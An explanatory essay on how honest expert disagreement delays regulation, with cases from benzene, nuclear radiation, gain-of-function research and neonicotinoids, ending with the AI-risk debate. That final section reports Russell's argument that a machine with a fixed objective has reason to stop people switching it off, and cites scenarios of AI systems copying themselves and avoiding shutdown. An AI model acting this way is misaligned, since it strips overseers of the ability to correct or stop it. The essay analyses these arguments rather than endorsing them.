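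The European Climate Law of 2021 legally obliges the European Union to reach net zero emissions by 2050, and it set up an independent scientific advisory board. In 2023 the board recommended a cut of 90 to 95 per cent by 2040. Negotiators for the member states and the European Parliament agreed on 90 per cent in December 2025, but they allowed countries to meet part of it by paying for cuts abroad, which the board had advised against. The scientists clearly influenced the number, but Green parties, cheaper renewable energy and worries about imported gas also pushed governments towards a high target.

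The International Court of Justice gave the IPCC its strongest legal endorsement on 23 July 2025, in an advisory opinion requested by the United Nations General Assembly. The judges had met IPCC authors before the hearings and treated the panel's reports as the best available science on the causes and consequences of climate change. They concluded unanimously that states have a legal duty to prevent significant harm to the climate. A state that fails to act, for example by continuing to license or subsidise fossil fuels, may be breaking international law. The opinion does not bind governments, but lawyers can cite it in national courts. Six days after the opinion, the US Energy Department published the report by its five scientists.

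## How real disagreement among experts delays rules

Shell escaped its court-ordered emissions target in 2024 because scientists had not agreed on how much a single company should cut. Shell did not have to manufacture that doubt. Expert disagreement is genuine when competent researchers would disagree even without any interested party's money. It can delay a rule for years, and it is harder to criticise than a propaganda campaign because everyone causing the delay may be honest.

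### Who gains when experts disagree?

Officials and voters who cannot judge a technical dispute tend to leave things as they are, so disagreement among experts helps whoever prefers the existing situation. That may be a company already selling a chemical, or neighbours who object to a power station that still needs permission.

In *The Political Impact of Technical Expertise* (1975), Dorothy Nelkin, a sociologist at Cornell University, compared two disputes in which experts disagreed. One was over a nuclear power station planned for Cayuga Lake, in New York State, and the other was over a new runway planned for Boston's airport. In both cases the developer commissioned technical studies and the opponents found experts of their own. The opponents only had to raise enough questions to end the developer's monopoly on expertise, even if their evidence was weaker, and neither developer got what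 it had planned. Beder (1998), in *Defining a Problem as Technical Depoliticises Decisions*, quotes Nelkin's conclusion that expertise becomes "a resource exploited by all parties".

In *The Impact of Technical Expertise in a Nonmetropolitan Siting Dispute*, Frankena (1983) found the same pattern in Hersey, a small community in rural Michigan where developers proposed a wood-fired power station in 1978. He classified the arguments made at a public hearing and in two years of local newspaper reports. When experts disagreed about the facts, both sides turned to arguments about values. The debate moved from forests and jobs to whether the plant would burn waste and whether the town would lose control of its own affairs. The developers withdrew in 1980 after the town passed an ordinance on hazardous waste.

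Adding fluoride to drinking water to protect teeth was also a change, so doubt helped its opponents. Mazur, in *Disputes Between Experts* (1973), reports that voters rejected it in more than 60 per cent of the 1,139 referendums that American communities held between 1950 and 1969, although the main medical bodies supported it.

Scientific doubt can hold back something new, but it can also delay rules on something already in use. Beder cites David Dickson's argument in *The New Politics of Science* that businesses and officials have hindered regulation by demanding certainty where scientists have only partial knowledge. Both effects can be seen in American nuclear power. Existing stations continue to run, but the country's nuclear output has not grown in thirty years, according to The New Atlantis' *Democracy and the Nuclear Stalemate*. High construction costs must explain much of that, but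 fifty years of argument about safety have probably also made building harder.

### How honest experts reach different answers

The American sociologist Mazur compared the fluoride dispute with one about radiation from nuclear power. In 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, who worked at a government weapons laboratory, warned that American radiation standards would allow many thousands of extra cancers a year. Victor Bond, of another government laboratory, calculated that nuclear power would cause almost none. Both sides multiplied the risk per unit of radiation by the yearly dose and the American population.

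| | Cases per million people per millirem | Dose (millirems a year) | Population (millions) | Cancer cases a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gofman | 0.94 | 170 | 200 | 32,000 |
| Bond | 0.1 | 0.001 | 200 | 0.02 |

Gofman's and Bond's answers differ by a factor of 1.6 million, and their choice of dose alone accounts for a factor of 170,000. Gofman used the highest average dose that the standards permitted, while Bond used the dose he thought people would actually receive. A good chairman could have established in an afternoon that they were answering different questions.

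The remaining factor of about nine came from a real disagreement. Gofman assumed that radiation causes every kind of cancer. Bond counted only leukaemia and thyroid cancer, the two that most experts accepted, which make up about a tenth of cases. The evidence for other cancers was thin. In one group of atomic-bomb survivors, for example, researchers had found six breast cancers where they expected 1.5.

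Experts could also read the same results in opposite ways. Among 80 people with a low dose of radium in their bodies, nobody had developed cancer, which suggested that there was a safe dose. Gofman and Tamplin replied that 14 of 40 people had developed cancer at a dose 100 times higher. If risk is proportional to dose, the expected number of cases in the low-dose group is 14/40 ÷ 100 × 80, or 0.28. Such a group would have no cases about three-quarters of the time, so the result was compatible with both a safe dose and proportional risk.

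Mazur found that positions hardened as the dispute went on. In October 1969 Gofman and Tamplin estimated 16,000 extra cases a year and wanted the limit cut to a tenth of its level. By August 1970 they estimated 32,000, plus at least 150,000 deaths from genetic damage, and wanted a five-year halt to new nuclear stations above ground. A supporter of nuclear power admitted that he had begun to resent any criticism of it, valid or not.

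In *Science Speaks to Power* (1986), David Collingridge and Colin Reeve explained why more research may not end such disputes. In ordinary research, specialists who share standards check each claim, and a wrong one does little damage. Once a costly policy depends on the claim, researchers from other fields join in, and opponents of the policy search for every weakness. Evidence that specialists would normally accept no longer seems good enough, and each new study gives the critics more to attack. In *The Limits of Science for Policy*, Collingridge gives the example of workers who cite scraps of evidence that a chemical is poisonous while their managers deny it.

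They called this the over-critical model. In *Science speaks to Power*, McDonnell diagrams it beside its opposite, the under-critical model, in which weak evidence passes without much scrutiny when everyone already agrees on a policy. Robert Kehoe's claim that lead was natural in the human body fits the under-critical model, because few people checked it for decades.

The over-critical model fits ozone less well. Governments and companies had a great deal at stake in 1987, but rival scientists still settled the cause of the Antarctic hole within weeks. This was possible because they could test their theories with an aircraft flown into the hole, and the disputes that last have no comparable test.

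### The benzene decision

Benzene is an industrial chemical that can cause leukaemia. In 1978 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from ten parts per million to one. Its evidence came mostly from workers exposed to far more than ten parts per million. OSHA's policy was to assume, unless somebody proved otherwise, that a substance known to cause cancer had no safe level, and to set the lowest limit that industry could manage.

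On 2 July 1980 the Supreme Court struck down the new limit by five votes to four in *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980). Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *Industrial Union Dep't, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Inst* (1980), describes the evidence of harm at ten parts per million as "sketchy at best". In the leading opinion, the justices wrote that OSHA could not make industry prove that a safe level existed, and that the agency itself had to show that long-term exposure to ten parts per million "more likely than not" presented a significant risk.

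Under this standard, OSHA had to show only that there was probably a significant risk, not that a worker would probably get leukaemia. Justice John Paul Stevens suggested that a one-in-a-billion chance of death clearly would not be significant and that a one-in-a-thousand chance might be. He also allowed the agency to make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them, so in principle it could act while experts disagreed.

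OSHA needed a risk estimate that would survive in court, and opponents could challenge every assumption behind it. The agency did not restore the benzene limit of one part per million until 1987. By then it had better studies, and estimated that 45 years of exposure at ten parts per million would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers. In a 1989 paper, William Nicholson and Philip Landrigan estimated that the delay would eventually cause between 30 and 490 deaths. The Supreme Court's ruling caused only part of the delay, because the Reagan administration was also in no hurry to issue new rules.

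A year after the benzene decision, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld OSHA's limit on cotton dust and ruled that the agency did not have to weigh costs against benefits. The rule was expensive, but few experts disputed that the dust caused brown lung, a serious disease.

### What to do with 1 per cent and 20 per cent

Suppose a new fumigant might permanently poison a region's water supply, and that the poisoning would cost $10 billion. One group of experts puts the chance at 1 per cent and another at 20 per cent. A ban would cost $500 million and remove the danger. Limiting the fumigant to sealed greenhouses would cost $40 million and halve the chance of poisoning.

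If the law allows a ban only when harm is more likely than not, there will be no ban whichever group is right, because even the more worried group puts the chance far below 50 per cent. Under the benzene standard, the outcome depends on what counts as a significant risk. If one in 100 is enough, even the less worried group's estimate justifies a rule. If the threshold is one in ten, the regulator must show that the more worried group is probably right, and the manufacturer only has to keep that question unresolved.

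An official could instead compare expected costs, multiplying the cost of the harm by its chance.

| Measure | Cost | Net benefit if the chance is 1% | Net benefit if the chance is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Greenhouses only | $40 million | $10 million | $960 million |
| Ban | $500 million | −$400 million | $1,500 million |

A ban is worth its cost if the chance of harm exceeds 5 per cent, and the two groups of experts disagree about whether it does. The official does not need to decide who is right, because a ban is better than doing nothing if she thinks the worried group has more than a 21 per cent chance of being right. That standard is much lower than "more likely than not", and a respected minority could meet it.

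The method of combining the estimates also matters. The ordinary average of 1 and 20 per cent is 10.5 per cent, which favours a ban. Many forecasters prefer to average the odds geometrically, which gives less weight to the higher figure here and produces 4.8 per cent, just too low to justify one. An official could have good reasons for using either method, and that choice would decide whether the ban goes ahead.

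The greenhouse rule pays for itself on both estimates, so both groups can support it without settling their argument. Collingridge and Reeve recommended looking for policies like this that do not depend on the disputed point. The 1963 test ban similarly avoided the argument over whether seismologists could detect underground explosions. But such a rule can leave a lot of danger in place. The worried group still sees a 10 per cent chance of disaster, and may find it harder to win a ban once everybody has agreed to a milder rule. On these figures, a ban is better than the greenhouse rule if the official thinks the worried group has more than a 43 per cent chance of being right.

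### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function experiments give an organism a new or stronger ability. The disputed ones make a dangerous virus more infectious or more deadly, so scientists can learn which natural changes to watch for. In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin announced that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-ins for people in flu research. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people.

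Accidents at American government laboratories in 2014 revived the argument. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have breathed in live anthrax, and forgotten vials of smallpox turned up at another government laboratory. On 14 July the Cambridge Working Group, scientists who had met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a halt to experiments that create potential pandemic pathogens until there was a credible assessment of the risks and benefits. About 300 people eventually signed its statement. Later that month a rival group, Scientists for Science, declared that researchers could do such work safely and that it was essential for understanding disease. It argued that well-run laboratories protected people better than limits on the kinds of experiment, and collected about 200 signatures.

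The two sides' estimates were even further apart than Gofman's and Bond's. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist in the Cambridge group, and Thomas Inglesby started from four infections in roughly 2,000 laboratory-years of work with dangerous organisms in the United States, or 0.2 per cent a year. They multiplied this by a 5 to 60 per cent chance that an infected worker would start a pandemic, which gave a risk of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 for each laboratory each year. Fouchier replied that in his own laboratory, with its respirators, vaccinated staff and quarantine rules, such an accident would happen less than once in 33 billion years.

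Much of that gap again arises because Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated the risk for the average secure laboratory, and Fouchier estimated it for a single very careful one. Fouchier's figure also assumes that several precautions would not fail together, which is hard to demonstrate. Lipsitch and Inglesby's figure is based on four accidents involving other organisms. Neither side could test its estimate, because the event had never occurred.

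In October 2014 the White House paused federal funding for experiments expected to make influenza or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS more dangerous in this way. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) stopped 21 projects and later allowed ten to resume. The Cambridge scientists' influence on the pause was *contributory*, since the White House also cited the laboratory accidents. Disagreement among experts usually delays restrictions, but during the pause the affected work could not go ahead while the experts argued.

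A consultants' report and a federal advisory board concluded that only a small share of gain-of-function research needed extra control. In December 2017 the health department ended the funding pause and introduced a framework for projects expected to create enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. A panel would consider whether a project's benefits justified its risks and whether there was a safer way to answer the same question. The panel reviewed only three projects in its first five years. Critics thought officials were interpreting the definition too narrowly, and after COVID-19 appeared in Wuhan, NIH and its opponents argued about whether work NIH had supported there counted as gain-of-function at all.

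The Biden administration published a broader policy in 2024, to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered his officials to replace it. His order ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China, paused it elsewhere and asked for a new policy within 120 days. Officials published that policy, which also covers mirror organisms, in July 2026, about ten months late. It rules out some experiments that the 2017 panel could have approved.

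The experts had not settled their dispute by then. The change came because a new president took office and many politicians believed that COVID-19 had escaped from a laboratory, though most virologists who had studied the question doubted it. The Cambridge scientists had given the politicians a case against the research, but they got a lasting rule only after twelve years, and after the pandemic.

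### Neonicotinoids

European governments restricted neonicotinoids, a group of insecticides, while experts were still arguing about them. Farmers usually apply neonicotinoids to seeds, and the growing plant takes them up into every part, including the pollen and nectar that bees eat. In the 1990s, French beekeepers began blaming them for bee deaths.

In 2012 researchers reported in *Science* that bumblebee colonies exposed to one neonicotinoid produced 85 per cent fewer queens, and that honeybees dosed with another often failed to find their way home. Critics replied that the doses were higher than bees would meet in the field. A British government field study in 2013 found no clear effect on bumblebees, but the comparison colonies had also picked up the chemicals.

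That January the European Food Safety Authority, the European Union's scientific adviser on food and pesticides, found that some uses of three neonicotinoids posed high risks to honeybees. It also found many gaps in the data. In April, 15 governments voted to restrict the three pesticides, while eight, including Britain's, voted against. The majority was too small to decide the matter, so the European Commission itself imposed the restrictions, which covered crops that attract bees.

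The main difference from benzene was the burden of proof. Under European law a company must show that a pesticide has no unacceptable effects before selling it, and the Commission can reopen the question when new evidence appears. Two of the manufacturers, Bayer and Syngenta, sued, and in 2018 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission needed only solid evidence that raised reasonable doubt about safety, even if scientists had not resolved the question. Gaps in the data therefore counted against the manufacturers, whereas in the United States they would have counted against the regulator.

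Later research gave mixed results. Bayer and Syngenta helped pay for a large field trial in Britain, Germany and Hungary. Independent scientists published the results in 2017, reporting harm to honeybees in Britain and Hungary but some benefits in Germany. Syngenta objected that 238 of the 258 measurements showed no effect, while nine showed harm and seven showed benefit. The objection is fair because about 13 results would look significant by chance alone, although the measurements were not independent of one another and bees in Germany had other flowers to feed on. In 2018 the food safety authority reviewed all the evidence and confirmed that most outdoor uses posed a risk to bees. European governments then voted to ban the three chemicals outdoors.

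Scientists had a decisive influence on the European restrictions, because the Commission could not have defended the restrictions in court without the authority's findings. Public pressure also helped, including a petition with more than two million signatures. Disagreement still delayed the rules. Five years passed between the partial ban and the full one, and several governments used emergency permits to let farmers continue using the banned products.

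### Telling a genuine dispute from a manufactured one

Funding is the easiest thing to check but, as with passive smoking, it proves nothing by itself. The manufacturers had an obvious interest in defending neonicotinoids, yet their objection to the 2017 trial was reasonable. No company was behind Scientists for Science, but many of its members depended on grants for the kind of research the Cambridge group wanted to stop. It helps to ask whether the dispute would continue without the interested party's money. Virologists and epidemiologists would almost certainly still disagree about gain-of-function research.

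Competence is harder to judge when a dispute requires several kinds of expertise. Virologists know how their laboratories work, while epidemiologists know more about estimating how an outbreak would spread, so either group can plausibly say the other lacks the relevant knowledge. Dissenters who have published nothing on any part of the question deserve less weight, including some of the physicists who defended the tobacco and oil industries.

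The best test of honest disagreement is whether people change their positions when the evidence changes, and the tobacco companies failed it. Britain voted against the neonicotinoid restrictions in 2013 and supported the wider ban in 2018, when its environment secretary said the evidence had grown stronger. But this test takes years, and honest people can fail it. Gofman and Tamplin's demands grew faster than their evidence, which Mazur saw as a normal effect of a bitter argument.

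### Science courts and other remedies

In 1967 the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed what became known as a science court. Opposing experts would argue the facts before scientists from other fields, who would report which claims held up and leave policy to politicians. A White House task force recommended a trial in 1976. Mazur favoured the idea, though he feared the better speaker might win.

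Mazur tested the first stage in a dispute over high-voltage power lines in New York State. Mazur, Marino and Becker (1981), in *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values*, describe how he refereed by post between two critics of the lines and four experts who thought them safe. The critics' first claims were impossible to refute. One, for example, was that nobody could show the likely biological effects to be harmless. After the other side objected, the critics revised their claims to specify a type of line, a period of five years, and measurable effects such as height, blood pressure and reaction time. The exchange also showed that the critics had misunderstood one opponent, who had never said that biological effects were impossible.

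The four supporters of the power lines then refused to go any further. Some feared that a public hearing would give the critics a credibility they did not deserve. Mazur and colleagues concluded that nobody has much reason to join a debate that is more likely to help the other side. Two of the three authors were the critics, so the account may be unkind to their opponents. But the refusal makes sense if doubt helps whoever already has the advantage, and here the companies expected to get their permits without a science court. No government has ever held a full science court.

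In joint fact-finding, the opposing parties choose the questions and the researchers together. The Health Effects Institute, which the American government and car makers fund equally, used a version of it on air pollution. In 1993 Harvard researchers had reported that death rates were 26 per cent higher in the most polluted of six cities than in the cleanest. When industry groups attacked the study, the institute gave the raw data to an independent team, which in 2000 put the difference at 28 per cent. That settled the dispute over the Harvard team's calculations, but critics went on to question whether pollution had caused the extra deaths.

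In an adversarial collaboration, rival researchers agree on an experiment, write down what each side expects, do the work themselves and publish the result together, usually with a neutral referee. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted the method and used it on his own findings. He had reported in 2010 that people's day-to-day happiness stops rising above an income of about $75,000, and Matthew Killingsworth had later found that it keeps rising. In 2023 the two, with Barbara Mellers as referee, reported that happiness levels off among the least happy fifth of people and keeps rising for the rest.

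That dispute suited the method because the data already existed and neither man's livelihood depended on the answer. Supporters of two theories of consciousness tried the method on a harder question. The results, published in 2025, contradicted parts of both theories, but neither side gave up its theory. Nobody can run a decisive experiment on pandemics that start in laboratories, but Lipsitch and Fouchier could have agreed on how to count laboratory infections, or how often respirators fail, and narrowed the gap between their estimates.

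Sarewitz doubts that technical procedures can settle a political dispute. His example is the 2000 presidential election in Florida, where George W. Bush's certified lead was 537 votes and machines had left more than 175,000 ballots uncounted. Counting votes is one of the simplest factual questions, yet the winner of a later unofficial recount depended on which ballots were accepted. The courts ended the dispute in 36 days without establishing the true number, and most Americans accepted the result because they recognized the courts' authority to decide. A regulator can do the same only if the law specifies who decides when the experts disagree, and what happens in the meantime.

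## What AI researchers disagree about

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for the neural network research behind today's artificial intelligence. Hinton and Bengio now warn that AI could wipe out humanity, while LeCun thinks people who fear this confuse intelligence with a wish to dominate. A great deal of company money is involved in the dispute, but the three would probably disagree even if no company had ever paid any of them.

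*The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026) describes a range of competing factions rather than two sides. Researchers disagree about at least four things: how likely a catastrophe is, how soon it could happen, which harms deserve attention first, and what governments should do. An answer to one question does not settle the others. For example, some of the strictest proposals for regulation come from people who think talk of extinction is a distraction.

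### How likely is a catastrophe?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, made the best-known case for worry in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). Engineers usually build a machine to pursue a fixed objective. If that objective leaves out something people care about, a more capable machine will do more damage. Whatever its objective, such a machine also has a reason to stop people from switching it off. For example, a robot sent to fetch coffee cannot fetch it once it is off.

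Russell and three colleagues worked out when a machine would leave the switch alone. Suppose it thinks an action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth +10 to its owner and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. If it acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2. If it lets the owner switch it off when the action is bad, the expected value is 0.6 × 10, or 6. In general, where u is the value of the action,

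E[max(u, 0)] ≥ max(E[u], 0)

A machine that is certain the action is good expects a payoff of 10 whether or not it disables its off switch, so it gains nothing by leaving the switch alone. Russell therefore wants machines that stay uncertain about what people want. The result assumes that the owner judges correctly, and nobody has shown how to give a large language model this kind of uncertainty reliably.

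Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely. In December 2024 he told the BBC that AI had a 10 to 20 per cent chance of causing human extinction within 30 years. He could think of almost no cases, other than a baby and its mother, where a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. He also stresses that many copies of a digital system can learn different things and pool what they learn, unlike human brains. Bengio relies less on numerical estimates. When he launched a United Nations report in July 2026, he said that "science currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, according to The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*.

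LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador answered the argument about goals in a 2019 essay, *Don't Fear the Terminator*, arguing that evolution gave social animals such as humans a drive to dominate, while a machine has only the drives its designers give it. LeCun accepts that a badly chosen objective could do harm, but he expects engineers to add safeguards and correct their mistakes, as they did with jet engines. But companies now train their systems on examples and rewards, and cannot simply write down the goals they want. LeCun replies that this is one reason to replace today's language models with systems that have explicit objectives and built-in limits. His optimism is therefore mostly about systems that nobody has built yet, and applies less to the ones companies now sell.

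Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. In a 2024 essay they pointed out that an insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire from past fires, and an engineer can estimate the risk of a reactor accident from a model of its parts. For extinction by AI there are no past cases and no accepted model, so a figure such as 10 per cent is only an opinion. They concluded that governments should not base costly restrictions on it. This is a good reason to distrust precise figures, but even without them officials still have to decide who bears the burden of proof.

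### What the surveys can show

The most quoted figures come from a 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a Californian research group that studies the long-term effects of AI. It invited researchers who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 of them replied, about 15 per cent. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports the results. The survey asked about extinction in several ways.

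| What respondents estimated | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI is "extremely bad", such as human extinction | 5% | 9% |
| Chance that AI advances cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power | 5% | 16% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14% |
| The same, because humans cannot control advanced AI | 10% | 19% |

The last outcome is only one way the second could happen, so it cannot be more likely. Yet the people who answered that version gave a median twice as high. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. This concern extends well beyond a fringe, but the results cannot show how common it is in the field, because 85 per cent of the people invited did not respond and their views are unknown. If 40 per cent of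 the respondents held that view, they would make up only 6 per cent of the people invited.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind these numbers. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a large AI conference, and 111 answered. Their beliefs fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, and others expected advanced systems to develop drives of their own. Even so, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent thought that people generally overstated those risks, so many evidently held both views.

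Field also tested whether respondents knew the ideas they were judging. About 63 per cent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the term, which refers to Russell's point that machines with very different objectives would share sub-goals such as staying switched on. The abstract gives the share who had heard of the term as only 21 per cent, which contradicts the paper's own table. The least worried respondents knew the safety literature least, and Field suggests that better explanation would help. But people who worry about a danger also read more about it, so the correlation does not show that reading would change anyone's mind. The safety researchers knew less about some standard machine learning methods. Their group seems to have had only seven members, because every average that Field reports for it is a multiple of one-seventh. Most of them came from an AI safety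 fellowship that Field had also joined.

These two clusters roughly match what Haas would call an epistemic community and its critics. Safety researchers share a value, a causal belief and a broad policy aim, but much of their profession does not accept their standards for judging claims, because their evidence includes thought experiments about machines that do not exist.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American group that studies prediction, ran a tournament in which AI specialists and superforecasters, people with an excellent record on short-range questions, discussed their forecasts for months. The specialists put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 3 per cent and the superforecasters put it at 0.38 per cent, and the discussion hardly narrowed the gap. The institute then ran an adversarial collaboration, published in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*,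 with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The worried group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent.

Neither group moved much towards the other after weeks of reading and debate. The researchers found little sign that either had misunderstood the other's arguments, and the two made fairly similar forecasts for the years up to 2030. They differed over what would happen after that, and over how much evidence a claim about an unprecedented event needs. They also looked for events before 2030 that would change people's minds. One of the best was an independent evaluator finding that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The groups expected that learning whether this had happened would narrow the 20-point gap between them by only about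 one percentage point.

The project had few participants, chosen because they disagreed, so it can explain why some well-informed people disagree but not how many do. Its estimates are also hard to combine, since the ordinary average of 20 and 0.12 per cent is about 10 per cent, while the geometric average of the odds gives 1.7 per cent. Answers can also depend on how the question is asked. When the institute showed members of the public the odds of rare events, such as death by lightning, before asking about extinction by AI, their median answer fell from a few per cent to about one in 30 million.

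In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public to each rate 15 possible developments, drawn at random from a list of 71 that ranged from AI creating jobs to AI regarding humans as a threat. The experts thought the developments more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did. In the fallout and ozone disputes, scientists backed public fears or raised the alarm themselves. Prominent AI researchers do this too, but the average expert may be less worried than the public.

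### How soon?

Hinton said in 2023 that he expected machines more capable than people within 5 to 20 years. He had once thought they were 30 to 50 years away or more. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, forecasts depended heavily on the question. Respondents gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. For the automation of every occupation, the date was 2116. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The forecast for tasks had been 2060 in the previous year's survey.

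Measurements of current systems support the people who expect rapid progress. In its preliminary report, the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) noted that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions written to be hard for AI, had risen from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months. By one estimate, the length of the software tasks that leading systems could complete had doubled every four to seven months.

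LeCun has argued that language models will not reach human-level intelligence because they learn mainly from text. He thinks a capable machine needs a "world model" to predict the effects of its own actions. The UN panel also expects the field to move towards world models, though it does not say that language models must fail first. Rapidly rising scores make current methods harder to dismiss, but question-and-answer tests cannot show whether a system can learn to act competently in unfamiliar surroundings.

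Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) is compatible with all these scores because it separates improvements in AI methods from useful products, and products from their adoption by hospitals, courts and factories. It argues that organisations and laws limit the speed of adoption, so the economic effects will take decades, as they did with electricity. The UN panel also cites electricity, which reached factories decades before productivity clearly rose. The panel reports that relative employment had fallen by about 15 per cent among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, while Danish data showed almost no effect.

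Their argument is strongest for activities that need permission, equipment and trust, and weaker inside AI companies, which can adopt their own tools at once. According to the panel, developers reportedly use AI to write 75 per cent of their new code, and some forecasters expect this to speed up further progress. An accident could also happen during a company's internal tests, before hospitals and courts have adopted the technology.

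### Which harms come first?

In 2021 the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two co-authors published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They warned that language models reproduce the prejudices in their training data and produce fluent text without understanding it. Gebru had left Google the previous December after a dispute over the paper. When an open letter in 2023 called for a pause in training the most powerful systems, the four replied that the letter was about imaginary risks, and that the real ones came from what companies were already doing: exploiting workers, taking people's data, filling the internet with synthetic text and images, and concentrating power.

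Their strongest point is that describing AI as a mind that might escape shifts responsibility away from the company that built it, which begins to look like a bystander or even a rescuer. Existing law on discrimination, copyright and consumer protection already applies if people describe AI as a product. The AI Now Institute, a New York research group that studies the power of technology companies, has argued on similar grounds that regulators should require companies to show that their products do no harm. This would reverse the usual burden of proof, as European pesticide law did for neonicotinoids.

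There is plenty of evidence of present harm. The UN panel cites lawsuits alleging that chatbots contributed to suicides, and more than 8,000 AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse that the Internet Watch Foundation assessed in 2025. Asked about the next 30 years, 86 per cent of the researchers who answered the 2023 survey thought that the use of AI to spread false information, for example through faked videos, deserved substantial or extreme concern.

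Hinton and Bengio do not deny these harms. They argue that a small chance that AI will kill everyone also deserves attention, and that testing, liability and incident reporting would help with both problems. The headline experiments suggest that the public can worry about both, but Bender and Gebru's complaint is mainly about officials and funders, whose time and money are limited.

### What should governments do?

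In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (*Science*, 2024), Bengio, Hinton, Russell and 22 others asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethics. They also wanted developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, to show that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits. They argued that governments cannot wait for proof of a harm that may be irreversible, and that only the developers have the information to show whether a system is safe.

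Others would forbid some AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks by themselves. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), by Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, argues that an agent free to write and run its own code beyond set limits could override human control. It also argues that systems that leave people some control offer a better balance of risk and benefit. Mitchell co-wrote the *Stochastic Parrots* paper too, so people who put present harms first can reach some of the same conclusions as Russell.

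Narayanan and Kapoor fear that trying to limit powerful AI to a few companies would make society more fragile, because one theft or mistake would affect everyone and outsiders would have less practice defending themselves. They prefer what they call resilience, which includes stronger cyber defences, protection for whistleblowers and better monitoring. This approach makes sense if harm arrives gradually enough for society to learn from it. Bengio fears that society may not get a chance to learn from the first serious failure.

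The investor Marc Andreessen made the best-known case against new rules in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), borrowing the economist Bruce Yandle's story of Baptists and bootleggers. Baptists supported bans on alcohol because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported them because they profited from selling it illegally. Andreessen argued that people who sincerely fear AI will act as the Baptists, and that large companies will use the resulting rules to shut out competitors. LeCun has made a similar charge, and worries especially about the effect on developers who release models for anyone to download. This is a real risk, because large companies can more easily pay for audits and lawyers. But legislators can limit it by applying the rules only to companies that spend very large sums on training, so that the incumbents bear most of the cost.

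### When the people giving warnings work for the industry

Tobacco and oil executives publicly played down dangers that their own scientists took seriously, whereas several leaders of AI companies have warned about the dangers of AI. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in 2025 that there was a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly", and his company went on building more powerful systems.

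Critics say the companies warn that their products are dangerous because this advertises how powerful they are, or because the companies want rules that suit them. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Amodei says that somebody will build the technology anyway, and that the world is safer if people who worry about it are among the leaders. An outsider cannot easily tell which explanation is right, and more than one may be true.

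The critics have interests too. Sacks was a technology investor for many years, and Andreessen still is. LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist when he opposed rules that would have affected the models Meta gave away, and he has since founded a company to develop an alternative to language models. Academic researchers also have such ties. Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, began in 2025 with money from several donors, including Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic.

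People who give something up for their views provide somewhat better evidence of sincerity. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 because he doubted that it would act responsibly. He refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million as a result. OpenAI later let him keep them. His refusal shows that he was sincere, but sincere people can be wrong, and Robert Kehoe may have sincerely believed that leaded petrol was safe.

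Access to evidence is a bigger problem than motive. Anyone with the right instrument could measure CFCs in the air, and the St. Louis researchers needed only children's teeth. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that private companies produced 91 per cent of notable new models in 2025. The companies also design most of the safety tests, and government experts mainly see the results developers choose to share. An outsider who suspects a company of exaggerating or hiding a danger usually cannot check.

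### Two attempts at an assessment

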